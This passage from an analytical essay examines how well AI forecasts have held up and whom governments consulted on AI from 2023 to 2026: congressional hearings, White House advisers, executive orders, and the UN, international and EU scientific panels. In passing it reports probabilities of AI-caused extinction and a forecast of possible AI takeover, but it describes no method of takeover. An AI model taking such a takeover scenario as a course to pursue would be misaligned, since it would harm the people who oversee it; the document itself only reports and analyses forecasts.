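This is almost exactly the long-run rate that METR had published in March 2025, so the panel had extended the old trend. Progress since 2024 had been faster, and Kokotajlo extended that recent trend. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), he put the current doubling time at four months, which implies about 6.4 hours (1.5 × 2^(8.4/4)). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

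Todd describes making the same mistake in early 2025. He could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he made a forecast halfway between it and the slower one. He had also misread benchmark scores, on which a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise two points a year expects it to reach 20% in a decade, but it needs only three or four more doublings to get there. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

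Superforecasters may have been slowest in 2022 because they had learned on geopolitical questions, where most things do not change and starting from past frequencies works well. A rule of predicting no change was hard to beat on the tournament's 38 questions for the same reason. But there was no past frequency of AIs winning olympiad medals. Superforecasters have since moved their forecasts further than the experts have. By spring 2026 they expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years earlier than the median expert's forecast.

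Not every pool consistently underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that volunteers' median forecasts for the end of 2025 were nearly exact on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%), too low on the hacking test Cybench (62% against 82%), and too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 81%). The volunteers were forecasting one year ahead, and people who answer such surveys probably follow AI closely. Errors in a forecast growth rate compound over time, so the same pool would probably have done worse over four years.

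### Money, jobs and growth

Pooled forecasts underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, but this error has only partly carried over to their forecasts of economic effects. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. People used AI for 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%.

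Todd and most forecasters expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and so far it has not. An older analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects capabilities to grow faster than they are put to use, for example because driverless taxis have to win approval city by city. If he is right, fast progress on tests is weak evidence that GDP will jump soon but better evidence that it could jump later, and a finance ministry would plan differently for each. Economists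 have only recently joined these forecasting efforts. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked 69 of them, along with AI specialists, skilled forecasters and the public, about AI's economic effects.

### Probabilities of catastrophe

Forecasts of disaster differ far more than forecasts of benchmarks. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Months of debate, with rewards for persuading the other side, barely moved either group. The median researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*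 that Christiano predicted in November 2026 a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A probability can be based on how often similar events have happened, as with car accidents, but no AI has ever wiped out a species like ours. It can be based on a tested theory, as with asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory of AI. It can also be based on a person's judgement, but that deserves weight only if the person has been accurate on similar questions, and there are no questions similar to extinction.

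A simple calculation supports them on the last point. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.38% chance of disaster and another gives 3% for each of a series of comparable, independent risks, and no disaster happens. Each risk that passes without a disaster favours the lower forecast by a factor of 0.9962 / 0.97, or 1.027. It would take about 112 of them to favour it by 20 to 1, and governments do not have that many comparable technologies to watch.

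Short-run accuracy does not settle disagreements about long-run risk either. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' scores on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-run risk. Accuracy on easier questions also may not carry over to harder ones. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that forecasts on about a million resolved questions across four platforms were well calibrated overall but systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

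Superforecasters underestimated how fast AI capabilities would advance, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem that their extinction estimate is too low. The chance of catastrophe by 2100 is the chance that very powerful AI arrives by then, times the chance that it causes catastrophe. LEAP already puts AGI by 2100 at about 80%, so raising that to certainty would multiply the risk by at most 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. Earlier arrival matters more through the second factor, because it leaves less time to make the systems safe, and benchmark scores provide little evidence of how much that changes the odds.

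Sarma and colleagues accept that the field lacks resolved forecasts with which to check calibration, but deny that governments must therefore wait. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and the consequences would be severe. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments likewise prepare for several AI futures, including very early AGI, and decide in advance what evidence would trigger a change of plan, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. They also want conditional forecasts, because an official given only a 20% probability cannot tell whether a policy would lower it.

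Gordon and Helmer defended Delphi on the grounds that the alternative is guesswork, and the same defence applies here. A government that ignores every estimate of catastrophe and does nothing is acting as though the risk were small, and nobody can check that judgement either.

How well the reply holds up depends on what the policy costs. Testing models, protecting their weights and planning for emergencies cost little enough to justify whether the chance of extinction is 0.38%, the superforecasters' figure, or 50%, Irving's, and they also help against lesser harms. A pause in AI development, which Lifland and colleagues and Christiano now want, would be expensive. If it removed a tenth of the risk, it would cut the chance of extinction by 0.038 percentage points on the superforecasters' figure and by 5 points on Irving's. Scenario planning does not show a minister which reduction to expect.

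## Whom governments consult on AI, 2023 to 2026

Officials who want to know how dangerous AI is, or how soon it will match people at most work, can ask company heads, scientific panels, survey organisers or forecasters whose past predictions have been scored. Since 2023 American leaders have mostly asked people who build AI or invest in it, while many other governments have relied more on international panels of scientists. Few of these advisers have given probabilities, and hardly anyone has checked their forecasts against what happened.

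### Witnesses before Congress

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Senate subcommittee, along with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the sceptic Gary Marcus. Altman asked for a new agency to license the most capable models. Senators choose the witnesses for such hearings, and in July they again heard a company head, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, alongside outsiders, the academic computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

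Amodei's forecast was the easiest to check. Extrapolating from existing systems, he saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. That period ended in July 2026, but "substantial risk" could mean a 10% or a 60% chance, and no committee is responsible for reviewing witnesses' past forecasts. The closest thing to a check came from Amodei's own company, Anthropic, which put stricter safeguards on a new model in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon.

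In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited more than 20 people to a closed meeting on AI, including Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. He said afterwards that he had asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and that everyone raised their hand. RAND's researchers had designed Delphi to avoid this kind of vote. The guests answered in front of rivals and senators, and the question was so general that agreeing did not commit them to any particular policy.

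### The president's AI advisers

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he made the venture capitalist David Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks worked part-time and stayed at his own investment firm. The White House gave him a waiver from conflict-of-interest rules, saying his remaining holdings were too small to affect his advice. Other White House officials working on AI also came from the technology industry. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had worked at the data company Scale AI, and Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

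People with this background know which companies can do what, and company heads will take their calls. But Sacks's advice on regulation also affected firms in his own line of business, as Feigenbaum's warning about Japan did in 1983. Sacks stated his forecasts as opinions, without probabilities. In August 2025, for example, he wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had proved wrong, because the leading models were converging in performance.

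The Trump administration also sought public comments and received over 10,000 before it published its AI plan in July 2025, though comments are hard to combine into a forecast. Company staff could also talk to officials directly. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (Long, 2025) describes a December meeting at which representatives of 24 technology companies discussed bringing AI into government science with Kratsios and the energy secretary.

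### The order Trump postponed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company limited access to it. White House staff then drafted an executive order on vetting advanced models. A draft shown to companies on 19 May called on developers to submit certain models for government review at least 90 days before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

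Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand. Some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the signing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*. Sacks, who had stepped down from his post in late March, telephoned Trump on the day of the planned signing, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

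How much the calls changed is uncertain, because Trump already leaned the same way. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who said the main reason for the delay was that the president "just hates regulation". The industry was also divided, with Anthropic and OpenAI in favour of the vetting. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Musk's company xAI, along with Google and Microsoft, had agreed to let the Commerce Department's AI centre test their models before release. That was 16 days before Musk reportedly helped to stop the order, so he probably objected to its terms and not to testing itself.

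The argument against the order rested on a forecast. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. In June 2025 Sacks had put Chinese models three to six months behind. On that estimate, a 90-day review would use up between half the lead and all of it, and a 30-day review between a sixth and a third. The actual loss would be smaller, because a review delays a model's release but not work on its successor. Nobody in the dispute published an estimate of that loss, or of the damage an unvetted model might do.

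Trump signed a new version of the order on 2 June without a ceremony. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that it gave the government up to 30 days to review a model and made participation voluntary. A source credited Sacks with the shorter window and the voluntary terms, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licences, which Altman had asked for in 2023.

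The order told several agencies to build classified tests within 60 days of how well AI models can attack computer systems. Measuring a finished model is easier than forecasting the next one and gives officials evidence that does not come from the companies. But outsiders cannot check classified tests. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the order gave the director of the National Security Agency too much discretion over which models to examine, and that the government could use it against companies it was fighting. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

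### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 the White House published an accord with AI companies and a new executive order. Vice President J.D. Vance said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The accord came out of talks with the companies about their responsibilities to the public, so the government's main advisers on those responsibilities were the companies themselves. Their advice did not always match their commercial interest. Amodei and Altman had called for slower development shortly before Trump met the industry's leaders (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026).

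The order directed the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows, while keeping the old legal definition for the time being. This could cause trouble for forecasters. If a tournament had asked whether the US government would announce by 2030 that it was using superintelligence, and the question had been carelessly worded, the change of name alone might have forced the answer to be yes.

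Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Sunday 4 October, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports. Its four leaders report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom a headline by Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, treats as the senior figure
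- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz

All four officials leading Trump's Super Intelligence Force trained as lawyers, as did the judge whom Churchill asked to settle the bombing dispute in 1942. The Force's job is to coordinate policy and talk to companies, consumer groups, religious organisations and others, so it does not need to make forecasts itself, but it will decide whose forecasts reach the president. Trump created it by announcement, and it has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its influence depends on the powers its leaders hold in their other jobs and on Trump's continued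 interest.

### The International AI Safety Report

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government got other countries to back a regular scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by Bengio. The latest edition is Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The report's named contributors include university researchers, think-tank staff and employees of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

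This arrangement lets governments comment without rewriting findings, but it does not produce forecasts that anyone could score. The 2025 edition noted that some experts consider losing control of AI implausible, others consider it likely, and others see it as a modest possibility that deserves attention because of its severity. That is an honest account of disagreement, and more than most panels publish, but an official still cannot tell how many experts hold each view or what "modest" means. The 2026 edition treats a slowdown, steady improvement and dramatic acceleration as all plausible for the pace of progress up to 2030.

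### The UN's scientific panel

The UN first sought pooled advice on AI through its High-level Advisory Body on AI, which worked from October 2023 to September 2024. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), reflects a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. In May 2024 the body also polled about 350 AI experts, and roughly seven in ten were concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. This was a rare official use of an expert survey, and it set a time frame, but it measured concern rather than probability. A respondent who put the chance at 20% could reasonably have been concerned, so the outcome cannot show whether the experts were right.

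The advisory body proposed a permanent scientific panel, which the UN General Assembly set up on 26 August 2025. Anyone could apply, though no country may have more than two members. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied, the secretary-general nominated 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Euronews (2026) reports a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel first met on 3 March and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, to lead it.

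On 1 July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report*, in time for a conference of governments in Geneva the following week. The members wrote it in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. Their main warning was that safeguards are not keeping up with AI's abilities, and that evidence may become clear only when it is too late to act.

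The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) drew on forecasting research, citing a survey of economists and others by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute. Its own forecasts, however, are mostly in words rather than numbers. For example, it wrote that the gap between AI's abilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The superforecasters and Irving could both agree with that statement, although their estimates of the probability of extinction differ more than a hundredfold.

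It also noted that the length of software task AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, and that if this continues, agents will "soon" do work that takes programmers days or weeks. An official could have turned this into a dated forecast. METR's figure for tasks completed 80% of the time stood at 3.1 hours in May 2026. Reaching a 40-hour working week takes

log₂(40 / 3.1) = 3.7 doublings

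which is about 15 months at the fast rate and 26 months at the slow one. "Soon" therefore means some time between August 2027 and July 2028. With those dates in the report, readers could have checked them.

### Who pays for the panel, and what its members own

Members of the UN Scientific Panel on AI must disclose to the UN any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The UN does not review or approve their findings. Critics accept the members' good faith but want to see the declarations. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and published no declarations by individual members. They add that the panel warned against relying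 on companies to assess their own safety, yet took much of its evidence about AI's abilities from developers.

The critics disclosed connections of their own. Dignum sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the critique, has received money from the Omidyar Network.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says governments agreed that the panel should be free of influence from big technology companies. Four of its 40 members, however, have their main jobs at such firms in the United States. Governments also did not want to put the panel's secretariat in the UN's digital office, which has its own policy agenda and competes with other agencies for money, but that office now coordinates the secretariat.

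The influence of four company employees depends on how the panel combines opinions. If all 40 members gave separate probabilities and those four each gave one 30 percentage points too low, they would lower the average by only 3 points and might not change the median at all. But the panel writes its text through discussion, and members who know what companies have not yet published may persuade the others, as von Neumann did in 1954.

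On 25 September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it assesses. The UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to the headline of Ahmed (2026), *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*. A conflict does not show that a donor changed a finding, but it does mean that the panel's assurances are no longer enough and readers need the itemised declarations that Tucker and colleagues requested in July.

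Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, found a different drawback of consensus. The panel defined AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act. He traces similar wording through OECD and EU documents since 2019, with each version mentioning the systems' designers a little less. A definition that 40 experts can all accept may be one that leaves out who is responsible for harm, although the panel itself wrote elsewhere that design and deployment decisions cause most of it.

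The two reports may also not be independent of each other. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, whose members cited an update to the earlier report. He also helps to lead LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety. The two reports may share errors, as forecasting bots that learned from the same text can. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, a figure used here only as an illustration, together they would be worth only 1.1 independent reports. Agreement between them therefore gives a minister less evidence than she might think.

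### The European panel and proposals for reform

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 experts selected by the European Commission. The experts must be independent of companies that supply AI and must publish their declarations of interest. They advise the Commission's AI Office and can send it a formal alert if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert about a named model is easier to check than a general warning, though the law does not require the experts to give a probability.

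Excluding company employees deprives the panel of some inside knowledge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* tried to combine independence with inside knowledge. It recommended a main committee of experts without direct ties to industry or government, advised by separate industry and civil-society councils. Each working group could include up to three people with industry ties.

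Tucker and colleagues suggest five reforms to the UN panel:

1. Publish the method for weighing evidence and settling disagreements.
2. Publish records of the deliberations.
3. Set out competing views, with consistent language for how confident the panel is.
4. Publish members' interests and donors' terms, and set up a committee that can exclude members from a topic.
5. Pool the donors' money, and separate the scientific work from the secretariat.

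The third item on the list would help officials most, because it concerns the advice itself. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. American intelligence analysts use it for probabilities as low as 55%, so an AI panel would need to print its scale beside its findings. The list includes no later check of the panel's forecasts. A panel that publishes a report every year could easily start each one by grading the forecasts in the previous one.

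### A Delphi study and a forecasting workshop

Researchers outside government have tried more structured methods. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-round Delphi study of European AI governance, run in mid-2024. Of the 203 experts invited, 29 took part and only 12 answered both rounds. The 22 first-round respondents included two from industry and five from EU institutions, and those five were in effect forecasting how well their own law would work.

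Respondents rated statements from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Eighty-one per cent thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up. That figure is the share of respondents who agreed, not an 81% probability. Only 28% thought it likely that strong global rules or institutions for AI would exist by 2030, though 86% wanted them. Unlike the RAND panellists who rated their favourite remedies as the most likely, these experts did not let their hopes raise their forecasts.

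The study's measure of consensus is weaker. Ojanen and colleagues added together neighbouring points on the scale and called 80% a high level of consensus. On whether governments would severely restrict large AI models for safety reasons in the next few years, 41% chose "unlikely" and 41% were neutral, which counted as high consensus even though the neutral respondents had not agreed that the event was unlikely. The organisers also did not show respondents the full first-round results, so nobody revised a forecast in the light of the others'. They used a variant, the Policy Delphi, which is meant to bring out disagreements rather than settle them and offers little as a source of probabilities.

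*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They estimated the probability that a government-led project would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone in the United States builds one by 2035. "Government-led" meant that the government decides when to start and stop training and also acquires the finished model.

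The organisers first showed them how often the government had led 35 past American innovations:

| Type of innovation | Share led by the government |
|---|---|
| Very large projects | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% |
| Technologies with civilian and military uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Earlier AI breakthroughs | 23% |

These shares average 52%. The participants settled on 34%, with the forecasters at 28% and the policy experts at 40%, so they probably gave more weight to the AI cases. They thought the most likely form was a consortium of laboratories (14%), followed by a single contractor (9%), and they gave nationalising a company 4%. They put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46% if the government led the project, or about 16% overall.

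The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Forecasters on Metaculus gave only a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI". Neither used the workshop's definition, so the three forecasts cannot be compared directly, but an official who had heard only Aschenbrenner would not have known how doubtful informed people were.

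The participants' average 90% range ran from 11% to 61%. By the organisers' measure, discussion hardly moved anyone, as first estimates accounted for 90% of the variation in final ones (an R² of 0.9). This shows that people kept their order, but the R² would also be high if everyone had moved up by ten points. Because so much uncertainty remained, the organisers advised preparing for both a government project and a private one.

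Governments still make little use of pooled forecasting on AI. For the Bletchley summit, Britain's Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030, including one called "AI Disappoints", but did not estimate how likely any of them was. The American platform INFER included questions on AI from 2022, but no government decision on AI since then is known to have depended on a tournament's forecast.

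### The answers side by side

| Body or episode | Who chose the advisers | Interests | Probabilities | Dissent published | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearings, 2023 | Senators | Company heads, alongside academics and critics | Rare | Yes, in public testimony | None |
| Schumer's forum, 2023 | Schumer | Many company heads | None | No, closed meeting | None |
| White House AI advisers, from 2025 | The president | Technology investment | None | No | None |
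| Executive order, May–June 2026 | Nobody: some advisers rang the president | Owners of and investors in AI firms | None | Only through leaks | None |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The White House | The signatories run AI companies | None | No | None announced |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | The president | Serving officials, one a former investor in technology firms | None announced | No | None announced |
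| International AI Safety Report | Britain chose the chair, and governments nominated an advisory panel | Mostly universities and non-profits | Mostly words | Describes disagreements | New editions update the evidence without scoring |
| UN scientific panel | The secretary-general proposed, and the General Assembly voted | Four members at US technology firms, and donors with reported ties to AI companies | Mostly words | No | None announced |
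| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | No ties to AI suppliers, with public declarations | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| European Delphi study, 2024 | The researchers | Few from industry, some from EU institutions | Rating scale only | Yes, full spread and comments | None planned |
| Workshop on a US-led project | The researchers | Forecasters and policy experts | Yes, with ranges | Yes, as averages by group | Possible once such an AI exists |

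The only row with real probabilities belongs to a group of 11 people whom no government had appointed.

### The case for individuals and the case for panels

Individuals are quicker than panels. The UN took ten months to get from a resolution to a preliminary report. Sacks and the other callers stopped an order in a day, and the replacement was ready 12 days later. Speed matters more for AI than for the subjects that older panels cover, such as climate change, where an IPCC assessment takes six to seven years. If the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, it grows between 3.3 and 8 times in the year between two UN reports.

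Quick decisions can also be poorly considered. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide. Officials reversed it 18 days later. Tucker and colleagues object that both steps rested on executive discretion, without any process set out in law.

Company insiders also know things that panels cannot learn from published research. Anthropic knew what Mythos could do before anyone else did, and after it announced the model, the treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them. The UN panel summarises existing research, so it would normally learn of such a model only after someone had published tests of it. But officials who test models before release, as the Commerce Department now does, depend less on what companies choose to tell them.

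A named adviser should also be easier to hold responsible than a committee of 40, especially while in office, when a president can dismiss the adviser and Congress can question them. Sacks had left his post when he made his call in May, so he had an adviser's influence without the duties. The Super Intelligence Force is easier to hold responsible because its four leaders and the people they report to are publicly known.

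The strongest point in favour of panels is that other people can read and check their advice, which they can't do with advice given by telephone. Tucker and colleagues published their objections a week after the UN report came out, and outsiders found the mistakes in the American Physical Society's laser study by reading it. Panels also serve governments that have no one like Sacks or Altman to call. The UN panel pointed out that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models themselves, and all of them can use its report.

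Governments could also ask each member of the UN or EU panel every quarter for a private probability on a few questions with set resolution dates, then publish the median and the spread. This would take members less time than 60 meetings, and it would give officials a pooled forecast to compare with the next confident prediction from an individual.

### Do forecasts move AI policy at all?

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argued in his May 2025 essay *Powerless Predictions* that better forecasts would change little. The essay appeared a month after *AI 2027*. He thought forecasters had been right about much of AI's direction, but the advocates closest to them kept losing. Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, California's governor vetoed a safety bill that relied on computing thresholds, and France turned the series of safety summits towards other goals. In Leicht's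 view, almost nobody turns forecasts into political plans.

He thinks AI policy moves only in short windows after a shocking event, such as a first major misuse or visible job losses. The events of 2026 fit this view well. Forecasters had warned for years that AI would become good at hacking, but the White House drafted its order only after Mythos had demonstrated it. The window closed quickly, and the order's opponents had better access than its supporters.

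Lack of attention cannot be the whole explanation. Vice President Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*, published weeks earlier. Sixteen months later he presented an accord in place of regulation. He may have found the forecast unconvincing, or he may have found it convincing and drawn the opposite conclusion, since the scenario also describes a race with China that a government might want to win.

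Leicht also counts mainly the policies that safety advocates wanted. But the forecast that China would catch up if America slowed down has influenced many decisions, including the fate of the May order. Nobody gave that forecast a probability either. It influenced policy because it supported what the president already preferred, much as Cherwell's figures had persuaded people who already believed in bombing.

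Leicht's remedy is for each policy organisation to bet on one forecast. A group that expects job losses to be the first AI crisis would ally itself with unions now and write its proposals for that crisis. If the crisis came, the group would have credibility and a draft law ready. If something else happened, it would be nearly obsolete. Leicht accepts that individual groups would fail, and relies on there being many groups with different bets.

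This could work as a way to prepare for several futures, but it would make choosing advisers harder. If ten organisations each bet on a different future, one may well be right whatever its skill. Ministers will then want to hear from that one, and will face the selection problem Denrell and Fang described.
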